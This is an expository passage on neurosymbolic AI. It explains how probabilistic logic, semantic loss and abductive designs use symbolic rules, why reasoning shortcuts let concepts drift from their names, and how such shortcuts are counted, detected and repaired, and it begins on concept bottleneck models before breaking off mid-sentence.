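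Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct answer more probable. Suppose the correct answer for this image is "stop". That rules out the last row of the table and raises the probabilities of the other three by the same factor. The probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.92, or about 0.217, and the probability of a red light rises from 0.9 to about 0.978. In a typical network, where each concept has its own output score, training pushes each score up in proportion to this change, so the push on "red light" is 4.5 times as strong as the push on "pedestrian".

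The adjustment would be the same if the driver had stopped for a pedestrian on a street with no traffic lights. A "stop" label doesn't show which concept was responsible, so most of the credit goes to the one the extractor already rated more likely. A "go" label is more informative because only the last row allows it, and it lowers the probability of both concepts. When the labels fit too many combinations of concepts, a system can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which its answers are correct and obey the rule but its concepts don't match their names.

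Manhaeve and colleagues also report a case in which training on outcomes alone was enough for the networks to learn to classify the individual objects. In a game with a coin and two coloured balls, the player wins if the balls match, or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. After five passes through 256 games labelled only as wins or losses, the system correctly predicted the outcomes of all 64 test games, and its networks classified the coins and colours correctly.

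### Three other uses of the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn the rule into a penalty during training. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, one network predicts both the concepts and the answer, and the penalty is

Semantic Loss = −log Σ_c 1[*c* and *y* obey the rule] · P(*c* | *x*)

where *y* is the correct answer. The sum is the one from the probabilistic design, so in the driving example the penalty is −log 0.92, about 0.08, if the correct answer is "stop". If it is "go", the penalty is −log 0.08, about 2.5. The builder multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual measure of error. After training, the rule drops out, and the car acts on the answer that the network predicts directly.

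Xu and colleagues originally used the penalty to learn from unlabelled data. A digit classifier has one output for each digit, and exactly one of them should be on, whatever the image shows. The penalty can enforce this without a label. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent.

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They usually compute "A and B" by multiplying the two degrees, and "A or B" as *a* + *b* − *ab*. For the driving example this gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as before, but the result does not always match the probability. "Red light and red light" means the same as "red light", yet its degree of truth is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 rather than 0.9. How an engineer writes a rule can therefore affect what the network learns, a problem that the Semantic Loss avoids. Training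 raises the degree to which the concepts and the correct answer satisfy the rule. At run time the system takes the most probable concepts and picks the answer that best fits the rule.

The term "grounding" in the literature on this design can mislead a reader who has Harnad's problem in mind. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), a symbol's grounding is the set of numbers the system assigns to it. Every symbol has a grounding in this sense, even one called "pedestrian" that responds to road markings.

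Abductive Learning trains a concept extractor by working backwards from the correct answer. The extractor guesses the concepts, and a reasoning module checks whether they lead to that answer. If they don't, the module lists the combinations of concepts that would, picks the one closest to the guess, and trains the extractor on it as if a person had supplied it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) took inspiration from a codebreaker's trial and error, so the method resembles the decipherments that Harnad contrasted with learning a first language.

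Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.3 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "red light", and the driver stopped. The most probable combination is that neither is present, but that implies "go", which contradicts what the driver did. A module that prefers the most probable correction will turn "red light" on, because a red light alone has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, against 0.18 for a pedestrian alone. If the driver actually stopped for a pedestrian, the extractor is then trained on a wrong label. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that later rounds of training can reinforce such mistakes.

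In the earlier image, "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9, so the best guess is a red light and no pedestrian, which already implies "stop". Abductive Learning trains the extractor to be more confident in that guess, which lowers the probability of "pedestrian", whereas a probabilistic predictor would raise the probabilities of both concepts.

### Which designs guarantee obedience

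Only the probabilistic predictors and Abductive Learning guarantee that the output obeys the rule, according to Marconato and colleagues. A probabilistic predictor gives zero probability to any answer that would break the rule, and Abductive Learning uses the rule to derive its answer from the concepts. A network trained with the Semantic Loss may predict "red light" and "go" together on an unfamiliar image, because nothing checks the two outputs against each other. Logic Tensor Networks use the rule at run time but can still break it. If the rule also barred a light from being red and green at once, and the extractor's best guess was that it was both, every answer would break the rule.

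*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) shows the benefit of applying rules at run time. It adds a layer to a network to correct any output that breaks the rules. One task was to find the lowest-weight path across a map from the game Warcraft II, divided into a 12 × 12 grid. An ordinary network produced a connected path to the goal 62.5 per cent of the time. Training the network with the layer and then removing it gave 60.5 per cent, while adding the layer only after training gave 100 per cent.

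The guarantee covers only the relation between the named variables and the answer. If the light is green and someone is crossing but the pedestrian variable stays off, a car that drives on still obeys the rule. Marra and colleagues therefore describe such guarantees as relative to a formal specification and dependent on the symbols having the same meanings in the model as they had for the people who wrote the specification.

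### The case for a symbolic interface

The clearest benefit is that an overseer can trace a decision. If the car stops, the overseer can see that the red-light variable was on and the pedestrian variable was off, and can check by hand that the rule gives "stop" for those values. In most of these designs the rule computes the answer, so the trace describes what the system did. Marra and colleagues point out that the trace does not explain how the network arrived at its concepts. In the Semantic Loss design, even the last step is hidden, because the network produces its answer without using the rule.

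A system can also reuse its concepts in new tasks. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums of single digits, made a small change to the program, and tested it on adding three-digit numbers. It kept most of its accuracy, while the ordinary network they compared it with could not handle numbers of a different length. DeepProbLog could do this because it uses first-order logic, whose rules can apply to any number of objects, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains. Similarly, an engineer could give an ambulance a different rule about red lights and keep the existing extractor.

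Formal verification becomes easier too. To prove that the example car never chooses "go" while its pedestrian variable is on, an engineer only has to check the four rows of the table. To prove the same thing about an ordinary network, the engineer would first have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. But the proof is about the variable, so it applies to actual pedestrians only as far as the variable tracks them.

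Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue more broadly that people need symbols to communicate with AI systems, whether or not the systems need them for their own reasoning. Without symbols, they say, people and AI systems would have to exchange raw data such as images and recordings of movement, which would put an intolerable load on people. They add that the vocabulary should come from people, because a system's internal abstractions may not match human ones.

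Their main examples are about advice and explanation. In EXPAND, a person helps train an agent that works directly on pixels. Marking the important regions of every image by hand would be slow, so the person names the relevant objects and an object detector finds the regions. Another system answers questions about why an agent chose one plan over another. It tests the agent's model on many samples and looks for a reason in the user's vocabulary, such as a condition that the user's preferred plan fails to meet. If it finds none, it concludes that the vocabulary may be missing a word.

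In this architecture, the agent still makes its decisions entirely from its internal model, and a separate symbolic description approximates that model. An overseer who reads the description may therefore miss what drives a decision. A neurosymbolic predictor shows the overseer more of how an answer was produced, provided that its symbolic rule determines the answer.

### Vocabulary, rules and computation

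Someone has to supply the vocabulary. Kambhampati and colleagues expect everyday concepts to take little effort to supply, because many systems can share the same detectors, but specialised fields may need their own concept lists and examples. They also expect every detector to make mistakes and every list to be incomplete. A system with superhuman abilities might have to teach people new concepts before it could explain itself.

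The rules are also hard to get right. Read literally, the driving rule makes the car stop for a pedestrian on the pavement but drive into a fallen tree. A designer can add exceptions, but each one brings more concepts to recognise and more cases to check. Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict rules can make a system perform worse, so a designer has to decide what each rule should be and how strongly to enforce it.

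Computation is another difficulty. The driving table has four rows, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles that number, so 30 concepts would give more than a billion rows. DeepProbLog avoids writing out the table. It selects the rules relevant to the question, rewrites them as one logical formula, compiles the formula into a circuit that shares repeated parts, and calculates the answer by adding and multiplying through the circuit. This often saves a lot of work, but Marra and colleagues note that the circuit can grow exponentially in the worst case.

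### How large these systems have become

Some of the slowness comes from engineering. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that the original DeepProbLog gained nothing from running its network on a graphics processor, because moving data to and from the ordinary processor used up the time saved. DeepLog compiles the logic into the same kind of program as the network, so both can run on the graphics processor. *XLOG* (2026) also moves the logic there. Other researchers change the reasoning procedure. *DPNL* (2026) explores combinations of concepts only as it needs them, and an approximate version can stop early with proven bounds on the answer's probability. *DeepProofLog* (2025) claims better scaling than earlier exact systems on digit addition, and applies its method to large databases of linked facts.

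Konathala and colleagues compared several systems on adding a list of handwritten digits, with a limit of five seconds per training example. DeepProbLog and two other exact methods handled two digits but ran out of time at 16. CASPER reached 1,024 digits and took about four minutes per pass through the training data.

CASPER achieves this by setting the variables one at a time. If a variable's most probable value would break the rules, given the choices already made, the layer shifts just enough probability to put the most probable permitted value narrowly ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but the rule allows only yellow. The layer raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the leading colour to 0.395. The output now obeys the rule, although the network itself had given another colour a higher probability.

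Konathala and colleagues reached 1,024 digits using full supervision, so their result does not show that a system can learn concepts from final answers at that scale. Finishing the calculation also does not guarantee a correct answer, because a classifier that reads each digit with 99.5 per cent accuracy will read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Preparing the rules can take exponentially long if they tie many variables together.

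On a Warcraft map with a 30 × 30 grid, the other exact methods again ran out of time, and the approximate methods that finished gave a valid path in less than 7 per cent of cases. CASPER's paths were always valid. Only 12.1 per cent of them were lowest-cost paths, but that was more than twice the rate of the best alternative.

*Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) criticises the standard benchmarks for using simple inputs and few concepts. The two MNIST tasks it describes have only ten concepts, and even a sum of 1,024 digits requires recognising only ten different digits. Marra and colleagues cite a larger practical case in protein design, where approximate methods have allowed training on several thousand interacting amino acids at once. But chemists already have an agreed list of amino acids and a reliable way to tell them apart, which is much more than an engineer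 has when trying to list everything that might make a car stop.

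## Checking whether the named symbols mean what their names say

Suppose the self-driving car with the two-concept rule stops at every red light and for every pedestrian in its test images. An engineer then finds that its internal variable "red light" switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, while "pedestrian" never switches on. The car has made no mistakes so far because, under the rule, it stops when either variable is on.

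The car has learned a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches the right answers using concepts that do not match their names. Measuring the accuracy of its "stop" and "go" decisions cannot reveal this, because a car with correct concepts would have made the same decisions. More images of the same kind do not help either. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts can persist even when the rule is correct and complete, the labels contain no errors, and the training images cover every combination of concepts.

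Image classifiers also use more familiar shortcuts, such as recognising horses by a watermark that appears on many horse photographs. Such shortcuts depend on an accident of the data, and testing on photographs without the watermark reveals this one. A reasoning shortcut can remain even when the data is perfect, because two concepts are interchangeable under the rule itself.

### Counting the readings that fit

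In a small task, one can count the ways of reading the inputs that fit the training data. Marconato and colleagues describe a digit addition task with two training examples. A pair of images showing a 4 and a 5 is labeled 9, and a pair showing a 3 and a 2 is labeled 5. The extractor reads each image separately, so learning the task means assigning a digit to each of the four images.

To fit the data, the digits for the first two images must add up to 9 and the digits for the other two must add up to 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), and six add up to 5. Any of the ten can go with any of the six, so there are 60 possible assignments, and only one is intended. A system could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right.

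Two more examples would remove the ambiguity. If a pair of 5s is labelled 10, the system must read a 5 correctly, and the first example then forces it to read a 4 correctly. If a 5 and a 3 are labelled 8, it must also read a 3 correctly, and therefore a 2.

Extra examples cannot fix the driving task in the same way. Suppose the training images already include all four actual combinations of pedestrian and red light. The extractor outputs a value for each of the two concepts, and a mapping specifies its outputs for all four combinations. On a clear road, the extractor must output that neither is present, since any other output would make the car stop. In each of the other three situations, the car should stop, and three different outputs make it do so.

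| True situation | Reports that give the right answer | Reports left after labelling "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |
| Mappings that fit (product) | 27 | 4 |

The 27 mappings include the intended one, the one in the opening example, and one that swaps the labels for pedestrians and red lights.

If people label the pedestrians in the training images, four mappings remain. In all four, the pedestrian variable is correct, and the red-light variable is correct whenever there are no pedestrians on the road. When there is a pedestrian, the car stops whether or not the light is red, so the training doesn't determine the value of the red-light variable.

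Extracting each concept from a separate input leaves only the intended mapping. For example, one camera might see only the traffic lights and another only the road, each with its own network. On a clear road with no red light, both networks must report nothing. If the road network reported nothing when a pedestrian was present, the car would drive on whenever someone crossed without a red light, and training would correct the error. The same argument applies to the traffic-light network.

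These counts hold only if the extractor treats all images of the same situation alike. A real network could use one mapping for daytime images and another for nighttime images, so it can go wrong in more ways than the counts include.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a general formula for these counts:

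number of mappings that fit = Σ_α 1[rule(α(*g*)) = rule(*g*) for every *g* in the training data]

Here *g* is a true combination of concepts, α is a mapping, and α(*g*) is what the extractor outputs when the true combination is *g*. The bracketed term equals 1 if the mapping leads to the right answer for every combination in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The formula points to four causes of shortcuts, each of which a builder can try to change.

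The main cause is the rule. If the extractor can learn any mapping, *M* combinations in the data that lead to the same answer multiply the number of mappings that fit by *M* to the power *M*. The three combinations that lead to "stop" therefore give 3³ = 27. If the labels instead recorded 0 for a clear road, 1 for a red light, 2 for a pedestrian and 3 for both, each label would come from only one combination, and only the intended mapping would fit.

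Gaps in the data add to the ambiguity. If the training images never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor can output anything in that situation, and the number of mappings rises from 27 to 36. In nine of those 36, the car would keep driving the first time it encountered both together.

The third cause is the training objective, which usually rewards only right answers. A builder can also require the system to reconstruct its input from its concepts, which it cannot do if it assigns the same concepts to two different situations. In the driving example, this requirement leaves six mappings, which shuffle the three "stop" situations without merging any of them.

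The fourth cause is the family of mappings the network can learn, and restricting that family can greatly reduce the number of mappings that fit the training data. When the data include all 100 pairs of digits, a network that takes both images as a single input can fit the sums with more than 10⁷⁸ different mappings. If the same network instead reads each image separately, only the intended mapping fits.

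How a system reasons with its concepts is not one of these causes. Marconato and colleagues showed that DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks share the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor always gives one definite report for each situation, so switching between these designs does not remove them.

In statistical terms, the concept extractor is not identifiable from the answers. Suppose that two combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. An extractor that reports the second combination whenever the first is present, but is otherwise correct, fits the training data exactly as well as a fully correct one, so no amount of this data can show which extractor is correct.

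If the count is one, a system that fits the answers as well as possible must have the right concepts on the kinds of input it was trained on. This holds only if hedging between concept combinations that give different answers makes the system less confident in its answer. Probabilistic predictors and the Semantic Loss meet this condition, but some other designs may not. A system that doesn't meet it could fit the answers perfectly by hedging between wrong combinations, even though no single wrong mapping fits.

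### What learning theory can promise

In 2024, Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from statistical learning theory, which studies how errors in training limit errors elsewhere. They measure a rule's strictness by counting the concept combinations that each answer rules out and averaging over the training data. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the images are labeled "go" and half "stop", the average is two. The highest possible average is three, because a correct answer can't rule out the true combination.

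Yang and colleagues proved that if the average falls below this maximum, some extractor gives perfect answers with an arbitrarily large error on the concepts. The error has no upper limit because it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts, and this probability can approach zero. The theorem assumes a network flexible enough to learn any mapping, and it does not show that training is likely to find such an extractor.

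Wang and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023 for cases where the same network reads each item in the input separately, as in digit addition. Their condition is that inputs made of one repeated item must give a different answer for each item, so two 3s can't give the same answer as two 4s. Addition meets this condition because two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. Exclusive or, which tests whether two bits differ, fails because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. A network computing exclusive or can therefore read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still get every answer right.

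When a rule passes, a low error rate on the answers limits the error rate on the concepts. Suppose a network reads a 3 as a 4 with probability *e*. It will then read a pair of 3s as a pair of 4s with probability *e*², which always produces a wrong sum. A low rate of wrong sums therefore keeps *e*² small. The limit is loose, since a 1 per cent error rate on the sums is consistent, up to a constant factor, with 10 per cent on the digits, and it gets looser as the sums get longer. The argument only works if pairs such as two 3s appear in the data. Such pairs never appear in the example with only two sums, which is why 60 assignments fit even though the extractor reads each image separately.

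A rule can also make some concepts harder to learn than others. Tsamoura and colleagues described this in 2025 with a system that learns to recognise digits when given only the larger of each pair. If every answer is equally common in training, zeros are easy to learn, because an answer of 0 can only mean that both digits are 0. If the pairs are random instead, nines become easier, because 19 of the 100 possible pairs have a maximum of 9 and only one has a maximum of 0. An overseer should therefore check the accuracy for each concept, because a good average can hide one, such as "pedestrian", that the system almost never recognises.

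### Shortcuts in trained systems

The counts show how many shortcuts are possible, but a trained network might still learn the intended mapping. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens by training DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two small tasks. One was digit addition, and the other was determining whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd or even. The training data covered every combination of concepts. For each design, they kept training new models until they had 30 that fit the answers almost perfectly.

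On the three-bit task, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 82.9 per cent of the Semantic Loss models and 100 per cent of the Logic Tensor Networks. When each design had to extract its concepts separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases. DeepProbLog's success at learning digits from sums in the original experiments therefore depended heavily on reading one image at a time.

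Separate extraction was not enough when the data had gaps. In a second experiment, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The pairs were chosen so that a system could swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The researchers tried three repairs: making the system reconstruct its input, adding an entropy penalty that encourages it to use all of its concept values about equally often, and supplying labels for concepts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A score of 100 is perfect.

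| Repair | DeepProbLog: answers / concepts | Semantic Loss: answers / concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: answers / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
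| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a repair, the Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on its answers and 0.2 on its concepts. It had learned to do the sums while misreading almost every digit. No single repair was enough for any design. Combinations worked well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but the Semantic Loss scored at most 61.5 on concepts, with reconstruction and concept labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because its answers come from a separate layer of the network, which makes it easier to compensate for bad concepts.

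They also ran a test on real dashcam images from the BDD-OIA dataset. A system had to choose among four actions, such as moving forward or turning left, using 21 yes-or-no concepts. They used only DeepProbLog because it is guaranteed to obey the rules.

| Training | Answers (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
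| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained only on concept labels | 64.8 | 60.3 |

An extractor trained only on concept labels scored 60.3, so even training directly on the concepts did not produce very good ones in this setting. Training on actions alone scored about 21 points lower. Adding concept labels closed that gap but lowered the action score by about three points, so an engineer who compared these systems only by their driving decisions would have preferred one with worse concepts. Annotators had also wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many images, and the system learned to report them as absent too.

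### Finding a shortcut

The most direct check is to compare the extracted concepts with human labels on a test set. In the idealised driving example, three labelled images are enough: one with only a pedestrian, one with only a red light and one with both. If the extractor identifies the concepts in all three correctly, it cannot have learned any of the other 26 mappings. Real extractors need far more test images because they can fail at night or in the rain, but the test set can still be much smaller than the labelled training set needed to prevent a shortcut. It should include situations in which one concept is present without the other, such as a pedestrian crossing at a green light.

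In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a suite of tasks and tools for this work. Its tasks range from digit arithmetic and visual logic puzzles to driving, and builders can customise them to make shortcuts more or less likely. One of its measures, collapse, is the share of concept combinations that a system never reports. The car in the opening example only reports "red light" or nothing, so it uses two of the four combinations and has a collapse of 0.5. A car that swapped red lights and pedestrians would use all four and score 0, although its concepts would be just as wrong. Anyone who uses collapse therefore also needs to check the concept errors.

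Another rsbench tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a system. It writes the conditions on a mapping as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the formula's solutions. Marconato and colleagues note that countrss assumes separate extraction because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a procedure that searches for a second mapping that satisfies the rules. In one example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both rules. If the second output is known to stand for 1, the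 third must stand for 2, but the first and last can still be 0 and 3 in either order. That leaves two mappings, although the paper gives the number as four.

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether any two concepts could trade places is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a system might learn the colours of a traffic light from a rule about their order: green follows red, amber follows green, and red follows amber. Swapping red and green would break the rule, but the system could call red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" and still satisfy it. A complete check has to consider longer rotations like this one. They also show that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and that counting the shortcuts (wrong namings that satisfy the rule) is harder still.

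If concept labels are not available, an engineer can train several systems on the same task and compare their concepts. Systems that have learned different shortcuts will disagree, which reveals the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training may lead every system to the same shortcut.

### When the rule changes

A shortcut does not harm the answers as long as the rule and the kinds of input stay the same. Marconato and colleagues therefore say that it does not make a system unusable if users need only accurate answers that obey the rule. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

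Reusing the car's extractor in an ambulance is one such case. Suppose the ambulance's rule lets it go through red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the extractor from the opening example switches on "red light" and leaves "pedestrian" off, so the ambulance drives on. The new rule is sensible, and the extractor has not changed since it passed every test in the car.

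Formal verification would not catch the problem, because a proof about what the ambulance does when its pedestrian variable is on would cover a situation that never arises. Verification is most vulnerable to this error when the extractor that defines "pedestrian" comes from another company, since the people writing the proof may know nothing about how it learned the concept.

A shortcut can also mislead anyone who investigates the system's decisions. When the car stops for a child, its trace shows a red light, so an investigator who trusted it might conclude that the car had misread a traffic signal and look for the fault in the wrong place. The confusion can also spread to concepts added later. If an engineer adds a rule about stop signs, the extractor may label those as red lights too, because the red-light variable already stands for anything that makes the car stop.

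Similar problems occur in systems that learn by acting. Umili and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door, while avoiding lava. The agent could collect the two objects in either order, so nothing in the task distinguished them, and it could swap their names without losing any reward. An agent that had swapped the names might go for the pickaxe if its next task required only the gem.

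### Repairs and their costs

Concept labels are the most direct fix, but people have to produce them, and labelling a few concepts or situations may not be enough. A network that is flexible enough can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still follow a shortcut on the rest. Ruling that out in the worst case requires labels for every combination, which is impractical with more than a few concepts. An engineer can reduce the work by labelling the concepts whose confusion would be most dangerous. For example, confusing a red light with a pedestrian is more dangerous than confusing it with a stop sign.

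Changing the rule can take less work. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the fact that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses at a green light, the system can then no longer label the pedestrian as a red light without contradicting its label for the green one. This helps only if the training data includes such scenes and someone notices which fact is missing. It doesn't work for arithmetic, because changing the rules of addition would change the task.

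Training on several tasks at once has a similar effect, because the concepts have to work under all of the rules. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, systems that learned digits only from the sums of three pairs scored zero on concepts. Systems that learned only from products scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned from both scored at least 98.3. Adding a second task requires another set of answer labels, and choosing a useful task can be difficult.

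In the example with 60 assignments, the choice of second task affects how many remain. If the system must also output whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it must output the product instead, four remain, because multiplication, like addition, ignores order, so the system can still exchange the 4 with the 5 or the 3 with the 2. Marconato and colleagues claim in their overview that the sum and product together leave only the intended assignment, but settling the order would require a third task, such as the comparison.

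Reconstruction needs no labels, but it requires a second network that turns concepts back into images. It prevents the system from merging different digits, because the second network could not draw different digits from the same concept. It does not prevent the system from swapping digits, so the 36 of the 60 assignments that give each image a different digit remain possible. In the driving example, reconstruction alone leaves six mappings, pedestrian labels alone leave four, and both together leave two. Reconstructing a street is much harder than reconstructing a digit, and may require someone to outline the objects first.

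Contrastive learning is easier to add. It trains the system to give the same concepts to altered versions of one image and different concepts to other images. Like reconstruction, it mainly helps prevent merging. The engineer has to choose alterations that preserve the image's meaning, since turning a 6 upside down produces a 9.

The entropy penalty takes even less effort to apply, but it comes with no guarantee. It pushes a system to use all of its concept values, though not necessarily for the right things. It could also do harm where concepts are naturally rare, as pedestrians are on a motorway. Smoothing stops a system from becoming too certain of any concept, but the system can still reach the right answer by splitting its certainty evenly between two wrong combinations of concepts.

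A compromise between labelling every example and labelling none is to label a few examples of each concept, as in a method that Andolfi and Giunchiglia published in 2025. The network turns each labelled example into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the concept's prototype. The system then assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. If the images of each concept form well-separated clusters, one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full labels would. Such clusters are plausible for handwritten digits but more doubtful for pedestrians, who may be in wheelchairs, half hidden by vans or only a few pixels high.

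Separate extraction can be the most powerful repair, as the first experiment showed, but it requires inputs that can be separated. Digits arrive in separate images, but in a street scene people have to draw boxes around the objects, or a detector has to find them, with some mistakes. A system that reads each object separately may still confuse properties of the same object, such as its colour and shape. This is a likely reason why, as Marconato and colleagues report in their overview, separate extraction did not remove all shortcuts on Kandinsky patterns, a kind of logic puzzle made of coloured shapes.

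The same overview reports that concept labels and prototypes both succeeded on those puzzles and on CLEVR, which uses pictures of three-dimensional objects, but that neither removed every shortcut on the driving images. It lists no evaluation of rule changes, smoothing or contrastive learning on digits, puzzles or driving, so the case for those three methods rests mostly on argument.

All these repairs assume a person has supplied the rule. If a system learns the rule together with the concepts, it can get both wrong in ways that cancel out. Concept labels then help less, because a system may learn accurate concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

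### Systems that report their uncertainty

If a shortcut cannot be removed, a system can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal in terms of confusion sets, which are groups of concept combinations that the training data does not distinguish. The system should give every combination in a confusion set the same probability. For the driving rule, the three combinations that lead to "stop" form one set, so when there is a pedestrian and no red light, the system should give each of the three a probability of one third.

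Many systems cannot do this because they treat their concepts as independent. "Pedestrian" is on in two of the three combinations, and so is "red light", so each should have a probability of 2/3. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are off is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the system would give "go" a probability of 11 per cent with someone in the road. Training penalises this and pushes the system to put all its probability on one explanation, such as a red light, although nothing in the data favours it over the others.

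Marconato and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with a method called bears, which trains several extractors in a way that favors different shortcuts. One might label every pedestrian as a red light, while another labels every red light as a pedestrian. Each gives the right answer, so their average does too, but the average is uncertain about the two concepts because the extractors label them differently. No shortcut is available for "green light", so the extractors label it the same way and the system stays confident about it. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, with a corresponding increase in computation.

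NeSyDM (van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a single extractor that fills in the concepts step by step, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. It matched or outperformed the bears method on how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and on the quality of its concepts for unfamiliar inputs.

Although neither method corrects the concepts, an overseer can use the uncertainty estimates to decide which concepts not to rely on, and an engineer can ask people to label the images on which the system is most uncertain. Choosing images this way with bears produced better concepts for the same labelling effort than choosing them by an ordinary system's confidence, which is often high even when its concepts are wrong.

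### Pretrained vision-language models as extractors

An engineer could also avoid training an extractor from scratch by using a vision-language model, a network already trained on a very large number of images and captions. The captions in effect serve as a large but untidy set of concept labels. The engineer can ask the model whether an image contains a pedestrian and pass its answer to the rule. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, because learning to match so many captions to images probably requires a model to keep basic properties such as colour and shape apart.

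If the engineer leaves the model unchanged, the driving rule cannot distort its concepts, because the model never trains on "stop" and "go". The remaining errors are ordinary recognition mistakes, some of which will show up as wrong answers. Further training on the answers would bring the old problem back, because the 27 mappings would fit the data as well as before. However, a model that starts close to the intended mapping may be less likely to drift away from it.

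In 2025, Debole and colleagues and Wüst and colleagues both found that pretrained models can fail to identify basic visual concepts. These results do not support treating such a model's concepts as correct. An engineer who uses a model's answers as concept labels therefore risks training the new extractor to repeat the model's mistakes. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but the engineer still has to test the concepts that matter on images from the system's own cameras.

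The risk is greater if the model also supplies the reasoning. Stein and colleagues (2025) studied models prompted to name the concepts in a problem and write a program to solve it. The models sometimes made up concepts that had little to do with the input, which the researchers called symbol hallucinations, yet the programs still gave accurate answers. The counting formula does not apply to these hallucinations because no fixed rule causes them. In 2026, Marconato and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether pretrained models themselves learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

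## Training on labelled concepts and testing for leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts people have labelled in its training data, and then computes its answer from those predictions. It learns the rule for getting from concepts to answers, which a neurosymbolic predictor is usually given in place of concept labels. The labels make a reasoning shortcut much less likely. But a concept score can match its label on every test image and still carry other information that the rest of the model uses, a problem known as leakage.

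### The two parts and how to train them

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays. Radiologists had graded the x-rays on a four-level scale and recorded ten concepts they use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

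The bird labels contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. The cleaned labels therefore describe the species, even in photographs where the wings are hidden.

The first part of the model turns an image into one score for each concept, and the second part turns the scores into an answer. An engineer can convert an ordinary image classifier by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for concept errors. The second part can be as simple as the single layer used for the birds, which scored each species by a weighted sum of the concept scores.

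There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels and sees predicted concepts only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the engineer trains the first part, then trains the second part on its predictions, so the second part can adapt to typical mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise

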